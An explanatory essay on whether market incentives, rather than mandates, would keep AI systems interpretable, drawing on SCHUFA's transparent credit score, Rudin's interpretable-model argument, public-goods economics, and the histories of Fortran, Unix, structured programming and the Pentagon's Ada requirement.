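# Whether competitive markets would sustain legible AI designs without mandates

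## What a legible AI design is and who benefits from one

An AI design is legible if a competent person can follow how the system produces its outputs. A credit score that adds up points from a short published table is legible. A deep neural network usually is not, even to the engineers who trained it, because it computes its output through many layers of arithmetic on millions of numbers that no person chose. Legible predictors predate deep networks; criminologists in 1928 used a hand-made point table to predict which offenders would break parole, and programmers in the 1970s wrote "expert systems" as lists of if-then rules. Deep networks later outperformed such methods in image recognition and several other fields.

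Keeping an AI design legible can make the system slower or less accurate, and can take more money or development time. A mandate is a requirement to build or document a system in a certain way, set by a law, a regulator or a very large buyer on terms that suppliers cannot refuse. Without one, a company will accept the drawbacks of legibility only if revenue from customers or its own savings make up for them. Whether they do depends on who benefits, and a good part of the benefit goes to people who neither build nor buy the system.

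### One loan application, two systems

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, is a private company with data on about 68 million people. In March 2026 it introduced a new score. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* reports that the new score uses twelve criteria, down from about 250 data attributes. SCHUFA tells consumers they can add up the points themselves. The maximum for each criterion below comes from mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, and the applicant is invented.

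| Criterion | Maximum | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | none | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 22 years | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 16 years | 81 |
| Time at current address | 94 | 21 years | 94 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 36 | has none | 36 |
| Current-account and card inquiries, past 12 months | 117 | three | 0 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | five | 0 |
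| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 66 | none | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | seven years | 0 |
| Status of instalment loan | 19 | still open | 0 |
| Mortgage | 55 | none | 0 |
| Identity check | 38 | done | 38 |
| Total | 999 | | 648 |

Her 648 points put her in the class "acceptable", which runs from 642 to 708. Suppose the lender requires "good", which starts at 709, and turns her down. She can see that the three account and card inquiries lowered her score by 117 points, and that without them she would have had 765 and gotten the loan. She can also dispute the result if two of the three inquiries fell within 28 days of each other, because SCHUFA counts such inquiries as one and her zero in that row would be a mistake.

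Now suppose the lender gives the same application to a deep network trained on its past loans. The network estimates a 9 percent risk of default, and the lender rejects the application because its limit is 8 percent. This time there are no rows to inspect. To give the applicant a reason, the lender has to use a separate method to produce an after-the-fact explanation of the output, because the network wasn't designed to be understood. The lender might fit a second, simpler model that imitates the network. Or it might search for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, and tell her that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

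The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against relying on such accounts in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). If a simple model matched the original everywhere, lenders could use it instead, so any imitation they need alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. If the imitation agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Even when the two models make the same prediction, they may do so for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could predict nearly as well from race, and anyone reading it would wrongly conclude that the original used race.

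Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the smallest-change account, because the lender can confirm the claim by running the network again with $1,000 less debt. But the applicant learns only one change that would get the loan approved, and not how much the other factors count. A loan officer who knows a relevant fact that isn't in the file can't work out how much it should change the risk estimate. With the table, the officer can at least see which facts the score leaves out.

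Rudin also disputes that legibility generally costs accuracy, at least where the data come as meaningful columns, as in a credit file. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted about equally well. The algorithm that found the list looks for the model with the lowest value of

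share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the error that the designer will accept in order to drop one rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule stays only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. When the short list does as well as the long questionnaire, the accuracy part of the legibility cost is close to zero. Labour remains: Rudin concedes that finding the best short model is a hard computational problem and takes expertise that many organisations lack. Her evidence is also strongest for structured data. For images she claims only that designers can build in some forms of legibility without losing accuracy.

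### Readable to whom

An AI system is internally legible if engineers at the company that builds it can read it, and externally legible if customers, auditors, regulators or the public can. A company can have a system its engineers can read and still keep outsiders from reading it, as seems to be the case with COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would count as an interpretable model if its owner did not keep it as a trade secret. Publishing every number inside a deep network would not make it legible to outsiders, because even the company's own engineers cannot read it.

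SCHUFA is somewhere in between. Within months of the new score's launch, Hampel and Heck's *Mehr Transparenz beim Schufa-Score?* reported that the bureau had created a false impression that only one, transparent score remained. FinanzNachrichten's *Bericht* relays that internal documents show SCHUFA had also offered banks a mortgage score since summer 2025, which is calculated differently and does not appear in consumers' app. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised a single score, and that it issues the mortgage score about 300 times a week, compared with about 300,000 times for the new one. It said it will publish the mortgage score's criteria once that score matters to consumers.

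On those numbers, the hidden score is marginal. Borrowers can see even less of how lenders make their decisions. Some large customers buy aggregated data for their own risk models, according to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, and banks decide by internal rules. A borrower can therefore check every point of her 648 score and still not know whether it determined the lender's decision.

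The table is also not a clear example of a market choosing legibility. SCHUFA cites changed consumer habits and the public's desire to control their data, while Mondaq links the reform to rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on automated credit scoring. Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa* that since 20 November 2026 the bureau has had to disclose what influences its score most. A German law that took effect the same day bars address data from credit scores. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026*, the text doesn't specify whether that covers how long someone has lived at an address, which is worth up to 94 points in the March table.

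### What the maker gains

Faster debugging is the private benefit with the best evidence. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. The significant gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and false assumptions, and trying again. This is harder with an opaque model that has an explanation attached, because engineers must troubleshoot both the original model and the one that explains it.

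Short designs also lead to fewer clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 11 percent of forms with 12 entries.

A company that finds faults before they hurt anyone can expect to pay less in damages, though readable records may also help the people who sue it. A legible design also makes staff easier to replace. A new employee can learn a twelve-row table in an afternoon, whereas someone who takes over a network from the person who trained it depends much more on notes, test results and colleagues' memories.

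Customer trust is less certain. SCHUFA advertises the "world's first completely transparent score", but borrowers read the table, while the companies that pay for scores are mostly lenders, shops and telephone companies. Some borrowers remain unconvinced. For *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the German consumer federation vzbv collected cases from March to May. According to Mittelstand Cafe's summary, people reported lower ratings with no change in their finances and got no concrete answer when they asked why. The federation's method does not show how common such cases are.

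Companies must weigh these gains against the income they earn from secrecy. Those that charge per prediction could lose most of their profit if a free three-rule list did the same job, and Rudin sees no clear business model for selling the list. Nearly all the savings on debugging and training come from the company's own staff being able to understand the design, so the company keeps those savings when it hides the design from outsiders.

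### What everyone else gains

Part of a readable system's value is that other people can learn from its failures. Rudin recounts how researchers noticed that their network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which labels the type of machine and has no medical content. Once they published this, every other team building such a system could look for the same fault without paying them. She contrasts this with the failure of a proprietary air-quality model, whose cause outsiders never learned. During the 2018 California wildfires, the model, made by BreezoMeter and used by Google, rated the air as ideal for outdoor activity while people were finding ash on their cars.

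A larger benefit is society's ability to check and correct the systems it depends on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have stayed roughly in line with human wishes because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over that labour and thought, deliberate steering will matter more just as it becomes harder. Opaque AI systems may be harder to regulate, and an economy run by AI might become too complex for people to make informed decisions about or to regulate at all. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken human control further, because companies that keep strict human oversight would lose ground to those that cede control to AI. If they are right, each legible system helps a little to preserve an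 ability that everyone relies on but that sellers cannot charge for.

This argument is about mechanisms, and nobody has measured how much one more readable product adds. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could keep up with AI labour at the speed and scale they foresee. Making a billion decisions readable may not make them easier to supervise if nobody has time to read them.

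### Which benefits a market can price

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson set out a theory of "collective consumption goods", which economists now call public goods (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and the supplier cannot easily exclude people who do not pay. Since everyone uses the same unit, it is worth producing if the sum of everyone's benefits exceeds the cost. A private seller applies a different test, because each user does better by letting someone else pay.

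James Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* acknowledges that the strict definition of a public good is highly restrictive. Two parts of legibility come close to meeting it: published knowledge of a failure and society's capacity to correct its systems. Savings on debugging do not meet it at all. A readable design meets it only in part, since any number of people can study a scoring table at once, but its owner can lock it away or charge for access.

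A spillover is a benefit or harm that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price. The concept covers more of legibility's effects than the concept of a public good does, because a spillover may affect only one person. When a bureau sells a score to a bank, the borrower is not a party to the sale, yet she loses the loan if the score is wrong. Rudin makes the same point about prisoners, who may serve extra years because of a mistyped entry while the company that built the tool is unaffected. If courts make the company pay for such harm, the harm becomes one of the company's own costs and is no longer a spillover. The lender's gain from a score it can read is not a spillover, since the lender can pay more for that score.

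Even when a benefit goes directly to the buyer, the seller may earn nothing from it if the buyer cannot verify it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence" for such qualities, adding to an older classification. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, illustrates the older categories with clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine, whose quality the buyer discovers on drinking it. Buyers remain unsure about a credence quality even after the purchase. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a customer who has paid for a repair and still wonders whether it was necessary.

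People can inspect the arithmetic in SCHUFA's table, and a business customer learns from experience how quickly a supplier fixes faults. Other claims are credence attributes, which buyers cannot readily check even after purchase. Examples are that an explanation matches what the network computed, that the score in the app is the one the bank used, and that a company's engineers can follow their own system. If buyers cannot tell true claims from false ones, they pay the same for both, and a seller who spent money to make its claim true has no reason to do so again.

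### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a legible design costs its maker 6 units of money more than an opaque one. It saves the maker 3 in debugging and 1 in expected liability, and customers pay 1 more for it. People outside the sale gain 4. The maker would get back 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 for the extra 6, a loss of 1, so it chooses the opaque design. Society would have received 5 + 4 = 9 for the same 6, a net gain of 3.

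| Situation | Cost | Return to firm | Benefit to others | Firm's result | Society's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 5 | 4 | −1 | +3 |
| Better tools lower the cost | 4 | 5 | 4 | +1 | +5 |
| Firm collects 2 that used to go to others | 6 | 7 | 2 | +1 | +3 |
| Government pays a subsidy of 2 | 6 | 7 | 4, less 2 in tax | +1 | +3 |
| Opaque rival performs better by 4 | 10 | 5 | 4 | −5 | −1 |

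Cheaper tools lead the firm to choose the legible design and also make society richer. Stricter liability or customers who pay more can raise the firm's private return. In the table, this only moves value from outsiders to the firm, so society's total stays at 3, but the firm now builds the legible design. A subsidy has the same effect if the government can tell a legible design from one that is only labeled legible. A mandate would also secure the gain of 3, but it would leave the firm 1 worse off unless the firm could raise its prices.

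The last row is awkward for supporters of mandates. At a cost between 5 and 9, the firm declines a design that society would want. Above 9, the firm is right to decline, and a mandate would do harm. Rudin's proposal avoids that harm as far as accuracy is concerned, because it would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions only where a legible model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate a legible one would be, which would at least quantify part of the cost.

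### Four questions for any case

Real products do not come with these numbers, but answering four questions gives a rough estimate of them, whether the product is a Fortran compiler or a protocol that AI agents use to communicate.

Who benefits from a legible AI design depends on who reads it. If the readers are the maker's own engineers, the company keeps most of the benefit and needs little outside encouragement to make the design legible.

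Who pays for the readability? Trouble is likelier where the reader and the payer are different people, as with borrowers and banks.

If outsiders cannot check that the artifact is readable, it is hard to sustain either a higher price or a subsidy for legibility.

The most important question is what happened when a less legible rival offered customers something faster or more accurate. Before customers have that alternative, a company may keep a legible design only to avoid the trouble of changing it, so we can learn little from its choice.

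## How high-level languages and structured programming replaced hand-tuned code

Until the mid-1950s, programmers wrote almost all software in machine language, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out directly, or in assembly language, which replaces the numbers with short codes such as CLA and STO. An expert could make this code very fast, but colleagues had trouble following it. In April 1957 IBM began distributing Fortran, a high-level language in which scientists could write formulas much as they would on paper, and a program called a compiler translated them into machine instructions. IBM's customers were free to keep using machine or assembly language, but by the autumn of 1958 Fortran was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the IBM 704, the computer IBM designed it for.

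### What hand-written code cost

John Backus, a programmer at IBM, proposed the FORTRAN project in late 1953, largely because programming cost so much. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that a computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If programmers and computer cost the same and debugging took half the computer's time, programming and debugging made up three quarters of the combined cost. Backus expected that share to rise as computers became cheaper.

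Earlier attempts to make programming easier had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Those computers had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, so programs spent most of their time in slow substitute routines, and a little extra inefficiency elsewhere hardly mattered. The 704 had the circuits and did this arithmetic about ten times faster, so any inefficiency in translated code would now be noticeable.

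A slower but more readable program still saves money overall if

(slowdown − 1) × cost of running the hand-written program < labour saved

where a slowdown of 2 means that the program takes twice as long. In their 1957 description of the system, Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, put preparation at about two-thirds of the cost of solving a scientific problem. They had expected Fortran to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. If we treat all preparation as coding and debugging, which flatters Fortran somewhat, the labour saved is 80 percent of 67, or about 53. The table shows how large a slowdown that would pay for.

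| Situation | Programming by hand | Running | Largest slowdown that still saves money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions reported in 1957 | 67 | 33 | 2.6 |
| Machine time at half the price | 67 | 17 | 4.2 |
| Machine time at a quarter of the price | 67 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 1957 prices, program runs four times as often | 67 | 133 | 1.4 |

Given the 1957 proportions, Fortran programs could have run at half speed and still saved money on average, but a fivefold slowdown would have eliminated the savings.

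Backus nevertheless believed that half-speed code would put the system in serious danger of rejection. Experienced programmers were convinced that nobody could automate efficient programming, and they had already heard glowing descriptions of systems that turned out to be clumsy. When his team toured customers in late 1954 and early 1955, most didn't believe that the compiler would produce efficient programs. In *FORTRAN*, Backus and Heising also recall the fear that unfavourable comparisons would lead people to reject the system. The last row of the table suggests that an average saving would also have done little to reassure a centre with a few programs that ran all night.

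### One formula, two ways of writing it

The first example that Backus and colleagues gave was a formula for one root of the quadratic equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. In Fortran it takes a single statement:

```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

Two asterisks mean "to the power of", and SQRTF takes a square root. The thirteen instructions below illustrate how an assembly programmer might have written the same calculation for the 704; they are not the compiler's actual output. The last column shows the calculation for A = 2, B = −14 and C = 20.

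| Instruction | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CLA B | fetch B | −14 |
| FDH TWO | divide by 2 | −7 |
| STQ H | store as H | −7 |
| LDQ A | fetch A | 2 |
| FMP C | multiply by C | 40 |
| STO P | store as P | 40 |
| LDQ H | fetch H | −7 |
| FMP H | multiply by H | 49 |
| FSB P | subtract P | 9 |
| TSX SQRT,4 | call the square-root routine | 3 |
| FSB H | subtract H | 10 |
| FDH A | divide by A | 5 |
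| STQ ROOT | store as ROOT | 5 |

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the Fortran statement, but to check the list they have to keep track of what H and P stand for at each point. If the programmer had typed FAD (add) instead of FSB (subtract) in the ninth line, the program would have returned about 8.2 instead of 5, and nothing on that line would look wrong. In the first Fortran programs, each statement replaced between 4 and 20 machine instructions.

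### How the compiler closed the gap

Backus's team considered designing the language the easy part. They spent most of their effort making the compiler produce fast code, and much of that work concerned how the code handled tables of numbers.

Suppose a table has 20 rows, and the computer stores it one column after another. The obvious way to find the entry in row I and column J is to compute its address from the address of the first entry, I and 20 × J. A program moving along a row would repeat that multiplication for every entry. A good assembly programmer would notice that each entry is 20 places after the last one and just add 20 each time. The Fortran compiler had to make the same improvement, but it did so only in loops written with the DO statement, because tracking every other way I and J might change was impractical.

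The 704 also had only three index registers, which are storage cells that track positions in a table. The compiler first produced a program for an imaginary machine with as many index registers as the program needed. It then simulated a run of that program, choosing the direction of each branch at random, to estimate which parts would run most often. Finally, it assigned the three real registers so that the busiest parts spent as little time as possible moving data in and out of them.

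The work took 18 person-years. In 1954 the team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and it kept giving that estimate until it finished more than two years later. According to Backus, no other compiler matched its handling of loops and tables until the middle and late 1960s.

In one early job that Backus and colleagues describe, a programmer wrote 47 statements in four hours after a one-day course and some time with the manual. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, so he studied the output, found a mistake in one statement, corrected it and recompiled. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and would not have made the program appreciably faster. Backus and colleagues admit that an example of a system's use picked by its developers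 is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.

Customers' later behavior is better evidence. Backus and Heising report that customers inspected the translated programs, found them acceptable and gradually used the system more. A survey of 26 sites in April 1958 found that more than half used Fortran for most of their problems. These figures also came from IBM's staff, but customers had the computers and could time a Fortran program against a hand-written one, so speed was not a credence attribute.

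Some drawbacks remained. The first compiler needed about a minute to translate a program that consisted only of the word STOP. A programmer who changed one line had to compile the whole program again. Fortran II, which IBM distributed in spring 1958, let programmers compile parts of a program separately and write parts in assembly language where Fortran was unsatisfactory.

The machine code became harder to read. Many instructions did not correspond to any particular Fortran statement. The compiler rearranged calculations so thoroughly that its own makers were often astonished, and usually only the person who had written the relevant section of the compiler could explain what had happened. Programmers put up with this because they didn't have to read the machine code. They looked for mistakes in the Fortran text, corrected them there, and recompiled.

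### Operating systems, where the penalty was larger

Slow code in an operating system slows down every user's programs, so in the early 1960s most developers wrote operating systems in assembly language. In 1964, MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric began Multics, an operating system meant to serve many people from one computer. Its designers instead used a high-level language, PL/I, and left less than 5 percent of the system in machine code.

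The compiler they used was poor. Corbató, one of the system's designers, reported in *PL/I As a Tool for System Programming* (1969) that its output was about two times worse than hand-written code. On a first try, even a good programmer typically produced something 5 to 10 times worse. Corbató blamed this mainly on people not realising how much machinery a short statement could invoke. One programmer declared a list of 37-bit items on a machine with 36-bit words. The declaration was readable, but it didn't show the programmer that the compiler would generate awkward code to handle items that crossed word boundaries. The best remedy the team had found was to have the compiler label such output "IDIOTIC".

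The team accepted this partly because the supervisor, the core of the system, takes up only part of the computer's time, which Corbató puts at 10 percent in some well-designed systems and perhaps 50 percent at the extreme. If a hand-written supervisor takes 10 of every 100 seconds, a version that runs half as fast raises the total to 110 seconds. If it takes 50, the total becomes 150. With a supervisor 5 to 10 times slower, even the well-designed system would need 140 to 190 seconds, which is why Corbató warned that a slowdown that large in the wrong places could make the system fail. As a last resort, the team could rewrite a critical part in machine language.

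Labour also helps explain the change. Corbató found that programmers completed about the same number of debugged lines a day in either kind of language, so they produced more working software in a high-level language, where each line did more. He expected most organisations to lose 10 to 20 percent of their staff each year, and each replacement needed at least six to nine months of training. The description of Multics ran to about 4,000 pages, and no single person could keep up with all of it.

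Readable code was also easier to cut. In less than a month, one programmer reduced the software that managed the system's high-speed storage drum from 50,000 words to 10,000, though without fully testing the result. Two others took less than two months to halve a program that controlled input and output. It then ran five or ten times faster in critical places, enough to outweigh the compiler's usual penalty. After seven years, Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen concluded in *Multics* that changes of structure and strategy had improved performance more than polishing the code or rewriting it in assembly language.

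Nobody built a second Multics in hand-tuned code for comparison, and some of these improvements came from dropping features. Corbató also doubted that PL/I deserved the credit over other high-level languages. He wasn't sure he would choose PL/I again, and said he would probably use Fortran if he had a firm deadline. Multics is also weak evidence about competition, because the US Department of Defense supported the research and Corbató wrote that the aim had not been to compete with normal manufacturers.

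Unix, a smaller system from Bell Laboratories, offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Its developers wrote the early versions in assembly language, then rewrote the system in C, a high-level language, in the summer of 1973. Ritchie and Thompson reported a year later, in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, that the new version was about one third larger. They considered this "quite acceptable" because the new version was much easier to understand and modify and could also do more, such as keep several programs in memory at once and let several users share one copy of a program. Some of the growth therefore came from new features rather than from making the code more readable.

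Ritchie and Thompson's Unix took up 42K bytes of a computer with 144K bytes of memory. If that version was a third larger than its predecessor, the increase was about 10K bytes, or 7 percent of the memory. They give no figure for any loss of speed.

Portability, the ability to move a program to a different kind of computer, was a later benefit. An assembly program is written in one processor's instructions and is of little use on another. Corbató still called portability a long-range goal "as yet unachieved" in 1969, and the Unix programmers gave it little weight at first. Around the beginning of 1976, two of them asked for a new machine to test the idea, in a memo Bell Labs has published as *Proposing a Unix Portability Experiment*. The machine, an Interdata 8/32, arrived in April 1977. The next year Johnson and Ritchie reported in *Portability of C Programs and the UNIX System* that they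 had moved Unix and most of its software to it. Moving Unix to a new machine still took work. *A UNIX™ Operating System for the DEC VAX-11/780 Computer* describes how the programmers rewrote the part of the C compiler that generates machine code and adapted the software for disks, tapes and terminals, but they started from the existing C code instead of writing a new operating system.

### Programs without jumps

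Programs written in a high-level language can still be hard to follow. In Fortran, a GO TO statement can send the computer to any numbered line, and a long program could jump back and forth many times. The routine below, simplified from an example by Backus and colleagues, adds up the numbers in ALPHA, a list in ascending order, and stops at the first one larger than ARG.

```
    SUM = 0
    I = 1
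10  IF ALPHA(I) > ARG, GO TO 20
    SUM = SUM + ALPHA(I)
    I = I + 1
    GO TO 10
20  PRINT SUM
```

A version without jumps looks like this:

```
    SUM = 0
    I = 1
    WHILE ALPHA(I) <= ARG
        SUM = SUM + ALPHA(I)
        I = I + 1
    PRINT SUM
```

If the list begins 1, 3, 4, 8 and ARG is 5, both versions print 8. The difference matters when the routine is part of a larger program. In the first version, a line hundreds of lines away might also contain GO TO 10, perhaps with a different value of I, and a reader has to search the whole program to rule that out. In the second version, the computer can enter the loop only from the line above it.

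The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general argument in a 1968 letter, *Go To Statement Considered Harmful*. He wrote that people are better at understanding fixed relationships than at picturing a process that unfolds over time, so a program's text should correspond as closely as possible to what happens when it runs. Without jumps, a person can describe how far a program has got by naming the current line, the number of times each loop has repeated and the active subroutines. Unrestricted jumps make it very hard to find any such description. The style Dijkstra favoured became known as structured programming.

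Two years earlier, Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini had proved that jumps are never necessary. A programmer can rewrite any flowchart using only steps in sequence and loops that repeat while a condition holds, though this may require extra variables to record which path the program has taken. The theorem does not show that the new version will be easier to read, and Dijkstra advised against removing jumps mechanically because the result might be no clearer than the original. Backus described structured programming as a modest attempt to bring a little order to a chaotic way of writing programs.

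The best-known success story is a system that IBM built to index and retrieve articles from the *New York Times*, described in F. Terry Baker's *Chief Programmer Team Management of Production Programming* (1972). The system contained about 83,000 lines of code and took 22 months and 11 person-years to build, or roughly 7,500 lines per person-year. Five weeks of acceptance testing turned up 21 errors, remarkably few for a system of that size.

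It was still one project, and the company that reported the result also sold the work. IBM picked capable people for the team and organised them in a new way, with one senior programmer writing the critical parts and a librarian keeping the records, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from avoiding jumps.

Controlled experiments isolated the effect of programming style better but used much smaller programs. In 1973 the psychologists Max Sime, Thomas Green and David Guest had people with no programming experience solve problems in one of two miniature languages. Those using nested if-then-else conditions did better than those using jumps. In 1979 Sylvia Sheppard and colleagues found that professional programmers understood well-structured Fortran programs better than deliberately tangled ones, but that a few sensible jumps made little difference. These studies support keeping a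 program's order of execution easy to follow, but give little support to a complete ban on GO TO.

In *Structured Programming with go to Statements* (1974), Donald Knuth considered how much such a ban would slow programs down. In one example, he made a table search about 12 percent faster by using jumps and checking two entries on each pass through the loop. He thought that an engineer should not dismiss a gain of that size in an important loop. But he observed that most programs spend most of their running time in about 3 percent of their text. A programmer could therefore write nearly everything for readability and use such tricks only in the few places where they mattered. The Multics team had made a similar compromise with machine language.

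### Who read the code and who paid for it

The people who read Fortran programs were mostly those who wrote them, or their colleagues. The same organisation paid for the computer time and the programmers, so it could weigh a slower program against fewer hours of programming. IBM paid for the compiler, but a 704 that was cheaper to program was presumably easier to sell. Neither IBM nor its customers needed to collect money from the public. In the previous section's terms, most of the gain was private, and internal legibility was enough to obtain it.

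Falling hardware prices helped, but they can't be the whole explanation. Halving the price of machine time raises the largest worthwhile slowdown in the table above from 2.6 to 4.2, even if the compiler doesn't improve. By 1974, Ritchie and Thompson could run Unix on equipment that cost as little as $40,000. But Fortran won over its first customers when computer time was still expensive, and Backus thought this was possible only because its programs were nearly as fast as hand-written ones. Compilers also improved. Multics eventually got a better one, which *The Multics PL/1 Compiler* describes as probably the first for that language to produce fast code.

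Programmers often kept using assembly language where it performed much better than more readable languages. They wrote critical routines in it and called them from Fortran or PL/I. But high-level languages became the default, and in some places the exceptions then dwindled too. On Unix, C eventually replaced assembly language altogether. This shift didn't need a mandate. The US Department of Defense did later require a readable language, Ada, for its own software, but by then high-level languages had been in wide commercial use for decades.

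The people who used the finished software gained much less legibility. A compiled program runs without its source code, so software companies could sell the machine instructions and withhold the source. Buyers of such a program may benefit from the seller's readable code through fewer faults and quicker repairs, but they cannot read it. IBM did send each 704 site a complete listing of the Fortran compiler in 1957, but nothing about Fortran required it to.

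### What carries over to trained networks

Companies that build neural networks also have to find faults and replace staff who leave, so they have some of the same reasons to want readable designs. But the labour savings mostly favour unreadable ones. A Fortran programmer got readable code by doing less work. Engineers building a neural network save work by supplying examples instead of writing rules, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers until the network gives good answers. Writing out rules for recognising a face or translating a sentence would take far more human work, making "labour saved" negative in the inequality above, and the result would probably perform worse.

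Cheaper hardware doesn't reliably help legible AI designs compete either. A readable Fortran program gave the same answer as its hand-written counterpart but took longer, and a faster computer made up for the delay. If a short list of rules recognises fewer faces than a network does, running the list on a faster computer won't make it recognise more. Cheaper computing may help engineers search for better legible models, but it also lets them train larger networks. The accuracy gap is much smaller for structured data such as credit files, as Rudin argued.

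Portability adds no pressure toward or away from legible AI designs. Programmers had to give up assembly language to move software easily between different processors. A neural network is already a set of numbers and arithmetic operations, so engineers can move it to another computer without understanding what the numbers do.

The most fundamental difference is that a trained network has no source code in the sense that Fortran programs did. Engineers write a readable training program, but it specifies how to adjust the network's numerical parameters, and reading it doesn't show how the finished network recognises a face. An after-the-fact explanation is a poor substitute for source code, because correcting the explanation doesn't change what the network does. The programmer in IBM's example, by contrast, fixed his mistake by rewriting one statement and recompiling the program.

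## Required readability in defence and aviation software

Programmers adopted high-level languages without a mandate, but the US Department of Defense still ended up with many systems that only their original suppliers could maintain. In 1983 it began requiring contractors to write new critical software in Ada, a language whose designers put readability ahead of the programmer's convenience. Civil aviation's software standard, DO-178, dates from 1982 and lets aircraft makers choose their own programming language. Its current version requires traceability, meaning recorded two-way links between each requirement and both the code that implements it and the test that checks it. The department dropped its Ada rule in 1997, but airliner makers still follow DO-178.

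### Why the Pentagon wanted one language

The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) estimates that US Department of Defense software used at least 450 general-purpose languages and dialects in the 1970s, but notes that nobody ever made a thorough count. Some were assembly languages for specialised processors, and others belonged to a single project or contractor. Each had too few users to justify developing good programming tools for it. The total cost of the department's computer systems rose by 51 percent between 1968 and 1973, even though hardware was getting much cheaper. Officials blamed software, but part of the increase may have paid for systems that did more.

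Often only the company that had written a system could maintain it. This was expensive for the department but profitable for the company, which faced no competition for the later work. Fortran's first customers had read their own code and kept the savings. The department wanted readable code, but its suppliers stood to lose business by writing it.

The department evaluated dozens of existing languages and concluded that none was suitable as a common language for embedded systems, the computers inside weapons, ships and aircraft. It wrote its own specification and circulated drafts named Strawman, Woodenman, Tinman and Ironman. It issued the last version, Steelman, as the Department of Defense's *Requirements for High Order Computer Programming Languages* (1978). Four contractors produced competing designs. A team in France led by Jean Ichbiah produced the winning design, which became Ada.

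### What Ada did for readers

*Design Goals and Sources*, a section of the Ada language manual, says the design emphasised "program readability over ease of writing". Ada's designers chose English-like words over coded symbols and made programmers declare every variable and its type before using it. Steelman had already ruled out abbreviated keywords and required a closing keyword for each block of code, so that a reader could see where the block ended. It also barred programmers from adding their own syntax, which a newcomer would have had to learn.

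Types do the most work. In the fragment below, the programmer has declared heights in feet and heights in metres as different types.

```
type Feet   is range -1_000 .. 60_000;
type Metres is range   -300 .. 18_000;

Height  : Feet;
Ceiling : Metres;

if Height > Ceiling then
   Sound_Warning;
end if;
```

If Height has a type for feet and Ceiling has a separate type for metres, an Ada compiler rejects a comparison between them. A C programmer would typically store both as plain integers, and the C compiler would accept the comparison. An aircraft at 9,000 feet under a ceiling of 3,000 metres would then set off the altitude warning, because 9,000 is more than 3,000, although the aircraft is about 840 feet below the ceiling. The Ada programmer has to write more code, but a colleague who opens the file ten years later can see which unit each number is in.

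### The requirement of 1987

The 1983 rule covered new "mission-critical" software and allowed waivers for several older languages. Contractors kept choosing those languages, partly because the first Ada compilers were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. In 1987 the department extended the requirement to most of the software it bought or wrote, and Congress added a similar provision to a defence spending law in 1990.

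A project that wanted to use a language other than Ada had to show that the alternative would cost less over the system's lifetime and request a waiver from an office near the top of the department. The National Research Council learned of only 31 waivers since 1992, 14 each for the Navy and the Air Force and three for the Army. Yet in 1994 only a third of the department's mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages was in Ada. Another 22 percent was in C, which had never been on the approved list. Since officials granted most requests, the Council inferred that many projects had not asked for a waiver.

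Some managers used Ada where it was a poor choice, because they feared that requesting a waiver would reflect badly on them. Others rejected useful tools for building screens and menus because the tools did not produce Ada. The Council also doubted that the officials in charge had the expertise to judge all the waiver requests they would have received if everyone had complied.

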